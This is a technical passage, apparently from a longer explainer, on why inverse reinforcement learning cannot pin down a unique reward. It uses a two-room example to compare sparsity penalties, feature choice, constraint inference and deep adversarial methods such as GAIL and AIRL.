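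The sum of absolute values is the L1 penalty. In another set of lecture slides, Martin justifies it by saying that small rewards are more natural. Under this penalty, a state gets a nonzero reward only if that adds more to the margins than the penalty subtracts. *Learning from humans*, an explainer in the online AI magazine The Gradient, reports that Ng and Russell's estimated reward became simpler as they raised the weight w. In Bayesian terms, the same penalty corresponds to the Laplacian prior.

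In the two-room example, with a cap of 1, the objective reduces to R(2) − R(1) − w(|R(1)| + |R(2)|). For any w below 1, the program returns −1 for room 1 and 1 for room 2, and the agent goes to room 2 even after the electrician swaps the buttons. For any w above 1, it returns zero for both rooms, the degenerate answer again.

The result changes if the engineer lets the reward also depend on the button. A unit of reward for "stay" in room 2 then adds 2 to the total margin, and a unit of penalty on either press the demonstrator avoids adds 1. A reward for "switch" in room 1 adds nothing, because it raises the margin in room 1 and lowers the margin in room 2 by the same amount. The table lists the chosen rewards in the order room 1 "stay", room 1 "switch", room 2 "stay", room 2 "switch".

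| Weight w | Chosen reward | Agent after the rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (−1, 0, 1, −1) | Ends up in room 1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | Moves back and forth |
| Above 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Has no preference |

The middle reward is as sparse as a useful reward can be, since it rewards only pressing "stay" in room 2. After the rewiring, that action moves the agent to room 1, so the agent has to return to room 2 before it can collect the reward again, and it alternates between the rooms forever. If the room reward is the true one, the agent's regret is 1/3 from room 1 and 2/3 from room 2.

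Preferring a wide margin cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, because shaping leaves the differences in value between actions unchanged. The room reward and the imitation reward, for example, both have a margin of 0.5 in each room. The preference can distinguish rewards that differ in how much the demonstrator's choices matter, which a flawless demonstrator's behavior does not reveal. It always favors rewards under which those choices matter a lot.

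### Degenerate rewards and imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. An engineer specifies an upper bound on each demonstrator's regret, and the feasible set contains every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

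Kim and colleagues require rewards to be nonnegative and to sum to 1, which excludes the all-zero reward but not the constant one. Every demonstrator has zero regret under a constant reward, so no number of demonstrations can exclude it. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver given only these constraints may return a constant reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. Their recovery theorems don't prevent this, because they limit how much the truly best policy can lose under any reward left in the set, and it loses nothing under a constant reward.

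They therefore add a selection rule. The engineer names a baseline policy that is clearly worse than the demonstrators, such as random action or, for a language model, the pretrained model before fine-tuning. The rule picks the feasible reward r that maximizes

Σ r(s, a) [d(s, a) − d₀(s, a)],

where d and d₀ are the discounted frequencies with which the average demonstrator and the baseline take action a in state s. A reward that values both equally scores zero, so the rule rejects it whenever some feasible reward gives the demonstrators an advantage. Two further devices can narrow the set beforehand. One requires actions that no demonstrator took to be worse by a fixed amount, and the other uses known gaps in performance between pairs of demonstrators.

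This rule requires choosing a baseline instead of w, and in the two-room example it can lead to the same reward. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and starts in either room with equal probability, while the baseline presses buttons at random. Pressing "stay" in room 2 accounts for 75 percent of the demonstrator's discounted steps and 25 percent of the baseline's. This gap is larger than for any other pair of room and button, so the rule puts all the reward there, giving (0, 0, 1, 0). This avoids the degenerate reward, but an agent with this reward still alternates between the rooms after the rewiring.

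Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. As they increased the number of demonstrators from 1 to 20, the loss of the truly best policy, measured by the learned reward, fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. A constant reward would have a loss of zero, so a low loss alone doesn't show that a reward is informative.

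Their second experiment is better evidence on that point. Five simulated demonstrators each used one arithmetic tool correctly and the others incorrectly, and a small language model learned from them to rate responses. The model ranked the best response above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time on average. A constant reward would score 50 percent. The maximum entropy method scored 32 percent because it fitted the demonstrators' combined data, which was mostly wrong. The experiment tests the regret bounds and the baseline rule together, so it does not measure how much the rule contributes.

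### What to count

The constant reward is less of a problem when demonstrators make mistakes. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticizes its common use as evidence that rewards are never identifiable, because a constant reward cannot explain arbitrary behavior under the maximum entropy model. In the two rooms, it would predict random presses. But rewards that differ only by shaping still predict the same behavior, so an engineer who knows how often the demonstrator makes mistakes must still choose among them.

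Suppose she chooses the reward function with the fewest nonzero entries. She can use the free values v(1) and v(2) to set any two of the four entries to zero, but never three. Six reward functions therefore tie, each with two nonzero entries.

| Reward | Sum of absolute values | Where the agent goes after the rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1), the room reward | 2 | Room 2 |
| (−1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | Room 2 |
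| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 | Room 1 |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1 | Room 1 |
| (−1/2, 0, 0, −1/2), the imitation reward | 1 | Room 1 |
| (−1/3, 0, 1/3, 0) | 2/3 | Room 1 |

The count leaves a six-way tie. Engineers often replace it with the L1 total, which is easier to minimize, and that breaks the tie. The total is a piecewise linear function of v(1) and v(2), so its minimum, 2/3, lies at one of these six corners. The reward at that corner assigns −1/3 to "stay" in room 1, 1/3 to "stay" in room 2 and 0 to "switch" in both rooms. After the rewiring, the agent loses 1/3 by leaving room 1 and nothing by staying, so it remains there. If it starts in room 2, it receives 1/3 for the press that takes it to room 1. Its regret under the room reward is 1 from either room, the same as the imitation agent's.

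If she counts rooms instead of room-button pairs, one nonzero value is enough, either 1 for room 2 or −1 for room 1. Both rewards send the agent to room 2. She has changed only what she counts, not the demonstrations or the preference for sparsity.

The L1 total also depends on units. Suppose the engineer describes rewards with two features, "being in room 2" and "departing from the routine". The room reward has a weight of 1 on the first feature, and the imitation reward has a weight of −0.5 on the second, so the imitation reward has the smaller L1 penalty. If she recorded each departure as 0.1 instead of 1, the imitation reward would need a weight of −5, and the room reward would have the smaller penalty. In the 100-cell grid, the goal reward's advantage over the imitation reward is so large that modest changes of units would not matter. But the engineer cannot tell from the behavior whether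 the advantage in her problem is that large.

### Rewards that seldom change

A reward can also be simple in the sense that it rarely changes over time. Shehab and colleagues consider maximum entropy demonstrators whose reward can change from step to step, such as an animal that explores, becomes thirsty and then heads home. Allowing a new reward at every step increases the ambiguity, so they look for the reward sequence that explains the policy with the fewest switches.

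Minimizing a count is usually computationally hard, but this problem has an exact solution in polynomial time. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. It uses bisection to find the longest final stretch that a single unchanging reward can explain, places a switch at the start of that stretch, and repeats on the remaining steps. Each switch comes as early as possible, so no other valid sequence has fewer switches.

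This works only if the reward chosen for a later stretch never makes an earlier stretch harder to explain. Shehab and colleagues state this as a lemma, but their proof changes the reward at only one step, which would introduce another switch. The lemma still holds, because adding the same shaping term at every step of a stretch adjusts the values at the end of the stretch and keeps the reward constant within it.

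In the two rooms, a preference for few switches can identify the room reward if the demonstrator knows which step is the last. The room reward depends on where a step begins, so it gives the demonstrator no reason to prefer either button on the last step. A maximum entropy demonstrator with this reward favors room 2 by a constant amount until the last step, then presses each button half the time. The room reward explains this behavior without a switch. The imitation reward explains it only if it turns off just before the last step, which counts as one switch, so the algorithm rejects it. But a demonstrator who follows a routine and stops caring on the last step would produce the same data, and the algorithm would be wrong about that person.

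Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm in a 25-cell grid over 50 steps, with five switches at random times. They scored agreement between the true and recovered intervals with an index that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The algorithm found all five switches when given either the exact policy or 8 million demonstrated trajectories. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 switches on average and scored 0.73, and with 200,000 it found 1.1 and scored 0.39.

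The number of inferred switches never exceeded the true number. The algorithm accepts any reward within its error bounds, and with less data these bounds widen and admit simpler rewards. Shehab and colleagues present this as choosing a simpler explanation when uncertainty is greater. But it also means someone with 200,000 trajectories would conclude that the demonstrator changed goals about once, when the true number was five.

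They also minimize the number of features behind the changing reward, without specifying those features in advance. If each column of a matrix holds the reward at one time step, the number of features needed is the rank of the matrix. Minimizing rank is hard, so they minimize the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which approximates rank much as the L1 norm approximates a count of nonzero entries. In a test with two true features, one for a home cell and one for a water cell, the method recovered both. The same rewards can be described in any basis of features, so they aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. The recovered features were the same for every action, although the method did not require this.

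They then planned with the learned rewards in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that trap the agent 80 percent of the time. The table gives the log-likelihood, under each policy, of trajectories from the best policy for the true reward. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Best for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
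| The old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Best for a drifting reward (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow's method) | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Best for a constant reward (maximum entropy IRL) | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward closed 94 percent of the gap between copying the old policy and knowing the true reward in the grid with barriers, and 73 percent in the sticky grid. With barriers, both rival methods did worse than copying. This is direct evidence that a simple reward can still work when the effects of actions change. But Shehab and colleagues built the true reward from two features, so it had the structure the low-rank method assumes, and the method restricted to a constant reward could not have represented a changing one.

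### Prohibitions and rules in place of rewards

Sometimes a short list of prohibitions describes behavior better than any simple reward function. A driver who never exceeds the speed limit may want to arrive soon but be subject to a rule. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the reward as known and infer which states, actions or features are off limits. They assume that the probability of a permitted trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Prohibiting some trajectories makes the remaining ones more probable, so the most likely prohibition rules out the trajectories with the highest total probability while still allowing everything the demonstrator did.

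Without further restrictions, the best-fitting constraints forbid every action in every state where the demonstrator did not take it, which is the imitation reward expressed as constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty on the number of constraints as the remedy, but the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially. Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a threshold. They prove that the chosen set removes at least about 63 percent of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

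In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found most of the true constraints. It missed a ban on one diagonal move that agents would almost never have made anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it could fit the data closely while adding many false constraints. Scobee and Sastry also learned a reward from people's walks across a floor without an obstacle, then applied the algorithm to the paths of 16 volunteers walking around one. It correctly inferred that something blocked the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the blocked cells and marked three free ones as forbidden. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle but risked adding more false constraints.

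The constraints an engineer infers depend heavily on the reward she assumes. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so constraint inference algorithms generally assume an observable reward. If the engineer assumes the room reward in the two-room example, she expects the behavior and needs no constraints to explain it. If she assumes that the demonstrator wants nothing, she has to explain everything by prohibitions. She cannot forbid a whole room or a whole button, because the demonstrator uses both rooms and both buttons. She can forbid "stay" in room 1 and "switch" in room 2, but an agent that obeys will remain in room 1 after the rewiring.

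Logical specifications can express tasks that a reward on single steps cannot, such as doing one thing before another. According to Scobee and Sastry, *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2018) computes the posterior probability that an agent is trying to satisfy a given true-or-false specification. Such specifications are easy to combine, as in "avoid the obstacles and reach the goal". But two equally short specifications can fit the same demonstration and lead to different behavior elsewhere. For a demonstrator who starts in room 1, "go to room 2 and remain there" and "press 'switch' once, then only 'stay'" both describe the behavior exactly. After the rewiring, an agent following the rule about rooms still goes to room 2 and remains there, while one following the rule about buttons waits a step in room 1 and then alternates between the rooms.

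## Limiting the reward to features chosen by people

An engineer can decide whether a reward is about rooms or buttons before seeing any behavior, by choosing which quantities the reward can depend on. She lists a few measurable features, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, and uses the data only to estimate the weights. The case for this approach is that designers often know what matters in a task but not how much. For example, a traffic planner already knows that drivers care about travel time and tolls, but she needs data to find out how many minutes a driver would give up to save a dollar.

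A short list of features also removes most of the ambiguity before any data arrive. In a grid with 100 cells and five actions, an unrestricted reward consists of 500 numbers, and even knowing a noisy demonstrator's policy completely leaves 100 of them undetermined. With five features, there are only five numbers to find. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a well-known success. Engineers represented an expert pilot's preferences with 24 features, learned the weights from recorded flights, and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced maneuvers.

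### Matching the demonstrator's feature counts

The reward is R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) lists the feature values for action a in state s and w lists their weights. A policy's expected return is then w·μ, where μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. Two policies with the same expected feature totals therefore have the same expected return for every choice of weights.

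Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm trains a learner to match the demonstrator's feature totals. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, a learner that matches those totals does as well as the demonstrator under that reward, even without knowing the weights.

Many policies can have the same totals. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random one, which makes the probability of a trajectory τ proportional to exp(w·f(τ)), where f(τ) contains the trajectory's feature totals. This form is exact when actions have certain outcomes, and the maximum causal entropy model extends it to uncertain ones. If f̄ is the average of f(τ) over the demonstrations, the average log-likelihood and its gradient are

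L(w) = w·f̄ − log Σ exp(w·f(τ))

∇L(w) = f̄ − Σ P(τ | w) f(τ)

with both sums over all possible trajectories. The gradient is the difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and those the current weights predict. If people carry a cup further from a laptop than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on distance from the laptop. It stops when the totals match.

Every local maximum of L is a global maximum, but L can be flat in some directions. Its curvature along any combination of features is minus the variance of that combination's total across trajectories. If a combination has the same total on every trajectory, the algorithm can add any amount of it to the reward without changing the fit. Shaping terms are like this, because their total depends only on where a trajectory starts and ends.

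### When a list of features rules out shaping

Under the two noisy behavior models, two rewards on states and actions are equivalent only if they differ by a shaping term averaged over next states. If both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, their difference is also a weighted sum of those features. Behavior therefore determines the reward up to an added constant exactly when the only weighted sums of the features that are also averaged shaping terms are constants.

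In the 100-cell grid, shaping terms fill a 100-dimensional subspace of the 500-dimensional space of rewards. A random list of up to 400 features would almost certainly satisfy the condition. But engineers don't choose features at random, and some natural features are shaping terms. Suppose an analyst studying cyclists' routes includes the change in height on each stretch of road as a feature, counting descents as negative. Every route between the same two addresses has the same total, so she can't estimate the feature's weight. She could estimate a weight for meters climbed, because that total varies from route to route.

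In the two-room example, the shaping term is −0.5Φ(1) for "stay" in room 1 and 0.5Φ(2) − Φ(1) for "switch". A feature that depends only on the room has the same value for both buttons, so these two terms must be equal, which requires Φ(1) = Φ(2). The shaping term is then the same constant for every room and button. If the feature list contains "in room 2" and a constant, the remaining rewards differ only by a constant, and if it contains "in room 2" alone, only one reward remains.

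Adding one more plausible feature can bring the ambiguity back. The room reward and the imitation reward differ by a shaping term equal to −1 times "in room 2" plus −0.5 times "departs from the routine". With both features on the list, weights of 1 − t and −0.5t fit the behavior equally well for every number t. The table shows the results of using different feature lists if β is known and the demonstrator has the room reward.

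| Features on the list | Weights that fit | Where the agent goes after the rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| "In room 2" | 1 | Room 2 |
| "Departs from the routine" | −0.5 | Room 1 |
| Both | 1 − t and −0.5t, for any t | Room 2 if t is below 0.5, room 1 if it is above |
| "Presses 'stay'" | None | Back and forth, for the weights estimated below |

The condition guarantees a unique reward, but that reward may still be wrong. A feature list with "departs from the routine" satisfies the condition as well as one with "in room 2", yet the resulting rewards send the agent to different rooms. The designer has to justify the choice of list using knowledge of the task.

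### When the true feature is missing

If the demonstrator likes room 2 but the engineer lists only "departs from the routine" as a feature, the learned reward still fits the behavior perfectly, because the weight goes to a feature that occurs together with the true one. The engineer therefore has no sign that anything is missing.

If the only feature she lists is "presses 'stay'", her conclusion depends on which steps she records. In ten steps starting from room 1, a flawless demonstrator presses "switch" once and "stay" nine times. With β = 5, the best-fitting weight is about 0.44, so the demonstrator seems to like pressing "stay" and to have pressed "switch" by mistake. With 100 steps, the weight rises to about 0.92, so more data make her more confident in the wrong explanation. If she records a single step from each room, the demonstrator presses each button once, the best-fitting weight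 is zero, and the behavior looks random.

A robot can treat apparent randomness in a person's behavior as a warning that its features may be missing something. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) infer β together with the weights. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1 because scaling the weights has the same effect as scaling β by the same factor. A low β for every choice of weights then suggests that the robot's features can't explain what the person is doing.

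In one experiment, 12 people were asked to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: the speed of the motion, the distance to the table and the closeness to the laptop. The robot compared 19 sets of weights for these features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, starting from a uniform prior.

When people tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its probability spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β, which was the warning Bobu and colleagues wanted.

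The warning failed when people received the same instruction but started from a different position. Some paths avoided both the body and the laptop, and from these the robot inferred with high confidence that people were protecting the laptop. Other paths were short and ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed low. When the robot used all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was low overall but slightly higher for the laptop. Varied demonstrations can therefore reveal a substitute feature, but only if some of them distinguish it from the true one.

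A low β can also occur when the right feature is on the list. The robot's table feature added up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path lowered the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually. Single demonstrations therefore produced a low β, although all 12 together indicated that the table feature mattered. Bobu and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong behavior model. They also warn that a richer set of possible rewards makes misspecification harder to detect, because one of them is more likely to fit the behavior.

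Another 12 people pushed the moving arm to correct it. One version of the robot learned fully from every push, and a more cautious version learned less from pushes that its features explained poorly. When the robot had a feature for what people were correcting, the two versions did not differ significantly. When it had no such feature, the cautious version ended significantly closer to the desired motion because it avoided learning the wrong correction, though it did not learn the right one. People also reported fewer unwanted changes with the cautious version, but no significant difference in how well it completed or understood the task.

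### How much a missing feature can cost

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure the possible damage. Their teacher has a reward w\*·φ(s), with w\* of length 1, and their learner sees only Aφ(s), where the matrix A may drop some features or mix them together. The teaching risk is

ρ(A; w\*) = max w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

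This is the length of the part of w\* that the learner can't see. It is 0 if she sees everything the reward depends on and 1 if she sees none of it.

One example is a corridor of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy goes to the right end and alternates between the last two cells. The learner observes only whether it is in the middle cell. Going to the left end and alternating between the two worst cells gives the same number of visits to the middle, so the learner can match the demonstrator perfectly on the one feature it observes and still get the lowest possible return.

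The teaching risk here is 1, because the learner recognizes only the middle cell, which contributes nothing to the reward. If she could also recognize the right-hand cell, the risk would fall to about 0.77, and if she could recognize both end cells, it would fall to about 0.45. A single feature equal to her position, from −2 to 2, would reduce it to zero. The number of features matters less than whether some combination of them reproduces the reward.

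Haug and colleagues prove that a learner who exactly matches the demonstrator's totals for the features she sees loses at most ρ times the largest possible distance between two policies' true feature totals. They also prove that if ρ is above zero, the truly best policy looks suboptimal to her under every reward she can express except the one that is zero everywhere, so the demonstrator seems to make mistakes.

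The second proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. In a finite environment this set has flat sides and corners, so the result can fail. In the two rooms, a learner who sees only the feature "departs from the routine" has a teaching risk of 1 for the room reward, yet the demonstrator looks optimal to her if she gives that feature a weight of −0.5. So an engineer can't count on apparent mistakes to reveal a missing feature.

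In simulations, Haug and colleagues divided a 20-by-20 grid into 100 blocks, gave each block its own feature and weight, and let learners see random combinations of the features. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many learners did well despite a high risk, so the bound is pessimistic in practice. This was especially true when later rewards counted for almost as much as early ones, because finding any good block was then enough.

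The teacher could also add features one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the teaching risk. Over 100 random grids, this worked much better than adding features at random and almost as well as simulating the learner's training with every candidate. But computing the risk requires knowing both the true reward and what the learner can see, so an engineer who is still trying to infer the reward can't use this method.

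### Finding features in demonstrations or asking people for them

One reply is to let the algorithm construct features from the demonstrations. In 2010, Levine, Popović and Koltun proposed a method that combines simple features into logical conjunctions, such as "in room 1 and pressing 'stay'". Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, write that the method performs well in environments with discrete states. But it is unsuitable for continuous ones. People must also still choose the simple features by hand, and conjunctions of those features must be able to express the reward.

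This approach can recover a combination that the designer forgot, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In the two-room example, conjunctions of "in room 2", "presses 'stay'" and their opposites pick out every pair of room and button, so they can express any reward, including every member of the equivalence class. The algorithm still needs another preference to decide which conjunctions to keep. Levine and colleagues' later Gaussian process method also relies on people to supply the features.

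Bobu and colleagues instead ask people to teach each feature directly. To teach "close to the laptop", a person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance is comfortable. They call this movement a feature trace, and the feature's value should fall throughout it. A trace with 31 positions, the average in their experiments, provides 465 pairs in which the earlier position should have the higher value. A neural network learns a feature that respects these orderings and has similar values at the start of every trace and similar values at the end. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations or corrections in the usual way.

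Traces provide information that task demonstrations lack, because they cover positions a good demonstrator would avoid. Each trace also shows how positions differ on a single feature, whereas a demonstration reflects all the features and their weights at once.

In tests with a real robot arm, Bobu and colleagues compared this method with deep IRL from demonstrations. When the robot already knew two features and an expert taught it a third, the method learned a reward closer to the true one than deep IRL did, at every amount of data tested. It still did better when 12 people with technical backgrounds but no experience of the method taught the missing feature in a simulator, even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations on the real arm.

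The results were less clear when the robot had to learn every feature from scratch. With expert traces, the method did better than deep IRL on rewards with two or three features, and about as well on the simplest reward once deep IRL had enough data. With novices' traces, it had no significant advantage. Errors in several features combined. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the simulator made teaching difficult and that real traces might work better.

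The method also assumes that people know which feature is missing and can demonstrate it. The novices only had to teach features that the experimenters described to them. An abstract feature such as comfort might be hard to demonstrate. The learned features also depend only on the state. In the two-room example, a person could teach "in room 2" by moving from room 2 to room 1, but could not teach "departs from the routine", because that depends on the button.

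### How route-choice models use features today

Transport researchers still choose many features by hand. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews models where a route's value is a weighted sum of attributes such as travel time, cost, turns, road class and reliability. Some of these models treat a trip as a sequence of choices between roads and, under stated assumptions, use the same equations as maximum entropy IRL.

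Planners can interpret the weights directly. If a minute of travel has a weight of −0.1 and a dollar has a weight of −0.5, a driver would pay 20 cents to save a minute, or $12 an hour. The ratio of the two weights doesn't depend on the overall scale of the reward. A planner can compare the $12 figure with other evidence about what people pay to save time, which would be much harder with a separate reward for every road.

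Omitting a feature can make a model's predictions fail when conditions change. Suppose drivers prefer motorways because travel times there are predictable, and a planner includes road class in the model but not reliability. The weight on motorways will then include the value drivers place on predictability. The planner's forecasts may be accurate on ordinary days, but when roadworks make travel times on a motorway unpredictable, the model will still predict that drivers favor it.

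Tran and colleagues see hand-specified values as a limitation and discuss hybrid models that keep the interpretable attributes and let a neural network add a correction. The correction can represent preferences that a weighted sum misses, but they caution that a flexible reward can also fit errors in the recorded trips and the effects of unavailable roads and congestion. A reward that reproduces current routes may therefore give poor forecasts for a new toll or a closed road. They find that evidence from interventions and from transfer between road networks is still limited.

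## Leaving the choice to the network and its regularizers

Deep IRL lets an engineer start without knowing which features matter. A neural network receives a raw description of the situation, such as a robot's joint positions or a map, and learns its own features along with the reward. Supporters expect the architecture and the regularizers to steer training towards rewards that also work in new situations.

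*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) shows how much work hand-made features can take. One table tennis robot it mentions needed the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow as a feature. With a hand-written cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) for putting a plate into a dish rack, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. With a learned cost network, it placed the plate correctly every time. In another task, a robot poured about 85 percent of its almonds into a cup after learning with a cost network, and none with a cost that had no hidden layers.

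### Training a reward network on visits

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the weighted sum of features with a network g(s, θ), where θ stands for the network's weights. The gradient of the fit becomes

∇L(θ) = Σₛ [μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]] · ∂g(s, θ)/∂θ

where μ_D(s) is how often the demonstrator visits state s and E[μ(s)] is how often the current reward predicts a visit. The algorithm computes a policy for the current reward, compares the visits and passes the differences back through the network. If the demonstrator visits a doorway more often than predicted, the doorway's reward rises, and so do the rewards of places that look similar to the network. With convolutional layers, the reward of a map cell can also depend on the cells around it.

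Wulfmeier and colleagues add weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, and treat it as the logarithm of a prior in a MAP estimate. Because the prior is over the weights, the rewards it favors depend on the network's architecture.

Training can determine which of several equivalent rewards is learned, even without a penalty. Suppose the engineer in the two-room example gives each pair of room and button its own adjustable number. She starts all four at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that improves the fit fastest. Shaping doesn't change the fit, so these moves have no component in a shaping direction, and training ends at the equivalent reward closest to the starting point. That reward is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1), the one the independent Gaussian prior selected, and it keeps the agent in room 1 after the rewiring. If she instead draws the starting numbers from a Gaussian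 with standard deviation 1, about 37 percent of training runs produce a reward that sends the agent to room 2.

Shared weights change which reward function training chooses. Suppose each reward is the sum of one number for the room and one for the room-button pair, all starting at zero. A training update that raises one button's reward also raises the other button's reward in the same room by half as much. This has the same effect as a prior correlation of 0.5 between the two buttons, and the agent still stays in room 1. If the engineer doubles the value of the room input, the correlation rises to 0.8 and the agent goes to room 2.

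These toy models are linear in their weights, but the reasoning extends to networks that stay close to linear in theirs during training. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) uses this local linearity to analyze two-layer reward networks. Wulfmeier and colleagues' network receives only features of the state, so in the two rooms it should return the room reward up to a constant, whatever its starting weights.

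### Guided cost learning and its two penalties

Wulfmeier and colleagues' algorithm has to solve a planning problem after every update, which is impractical for a robot arm whose dynamics nobody knows exactly. Finn and colleagues estimate the fit from sampled trajectories instead. They minimize

average cost of the demonstrations + log of the average of exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) over the samples

where c(τ) is the cost of trajectory τ and q(τ) is the probability of sampling it. They keep improving the sampling policy under the current cost, so new samples concentrate on trajectories that currently have a low cost.

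They regard penalties on the size of the weights as often too weak for large networks, because different weights can have very different effects on the cost. They add two penalties on how the cost changes along a trajectory:

- Smoothness: Σ [(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]²
- Monotonicity: Σ [max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)]²

Here xₜ is the state at step t. The smoothness penalty applies to both demonstrations and samples and discourages sudden changes in slope. The monotonicity penalty applies only to demonstrations and is based on the idea that someone reaching for a target makes steady progress. Finn and colleagues write that the monotonicity penalty makes the cost fall strictly, but their formula penalizes only rises of more than 1. With +1 in place of −1, it would penalize any step on which the cost fell by less than 1.

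In simulation, the smoothness penalty improved the robot's performance in all four settings and the monotonicity penalty improved it in three. Finn and colleagues also initialize the network as the identity function because they prefer simple costs, and they report that this improved generalization.

The learned cost depends only on the state, apart from a fixed penalty on effort. If both buttons take equal effort, it should therefore match the room reward up to a constant in the two rooms. Neither regularizer determines that constant, since both depend only on differences in cost. The smoothness regularizer can only shrink the difference between the rooms, which worsens the fit.

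If the network could also see the button, the smoothness penalty would favor the imitation reward on a perfect demonstration, because that reward's cost is 0 at every step, while the room reward's cost drops by 1 when the agent enters room 2 and then stays level. The monotonicity penalty with +1 would favor the room reward, because it counts that drop as progress. An engineer who believes that tasks consist of reaching goals can express this belief with a monotonicity penalty, but the penalty suits tasks that end at a target better than tasks that go on indefinitely.

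### Why perfect imitation leaves no reward behind

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain what a regularizer on the cost does to the resulting policy. Let ρ be a policy's discounted frequencies of state-action pairs. They prove that inferring a cost with regularizer ψ and then planning with it gives the policy that minimizes

−H(π) + ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

where H is the policy's causal entropy, ρ_E contains the demonstrator's frequencies, and ψ\*(x) is the largest value of c·x − ψ(c) over all costs c. Choosing a regularizer therefore amounts to choosing how to measure the mismatch between learner and demonstrator. With a constant ψ, the learner matches every frequency exactly. A ψ that is zero for weighted sums of listed features and infinite for every other cost gives the feature-matching methods.

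Their own regularizer allows any negative cost. It is the demonstrator's average of −c − log(1 − eᶜ), which is lowest when demonstrated steps have a cost of about −0.69 and grows without limit as those costs approach zero or become very negative. With this choice, the mismatch can be computed by training a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish the learner's steps from the demonstrator's. If D(s, a) is the probability that a step came from the learner, the best discriminator is

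D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a))

The learner uses log D as its cost, so it moves towards steps that the demonstrator takes more often than the learner does. Once the frequencies match, D is 1/2 and the cost is log(1/2) on every step they take. In the two rooms, an agent with this constant cost has no reason to prefer either button. Fu and colleagues therefore consider the discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

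Ho and Ermon want the policy, so this isn't a flaw for them. Adding a bonus for randomness generally keeps the learner from reaching a perfect match, so the discriminator retains some information about the reward. They used this bonus in only one of their nine tasks.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), Fu and colleagues' method, builds the policy into the discriminator so that the reward remains when imitation is perfect. Here D is the probability that a step came from the demonstrator:

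D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

The learner's action probabilities π are known, so training only has to find f. The learner maximizes log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. The sum of this over a trajectory is the return under f plus the bonus for randomness. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is again 1/2, which now implies exp(f) = π_E(a|s), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. So f equals log π_E, the advantage function under the maximum causal entropy model.

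For a demonstrator who presses the better button about 92 percent of the time, f is −0.08 for that button and −2.58 for the other. Multiplying these values by 0.2, the bonus weight that corresponds to β = 5, gives the imitation reward minus a constant of about 0.02. If the demonstrator always pressed the better button, f would be minus infinity for the other one.

Fu and colleagues then split f into two parts:

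f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

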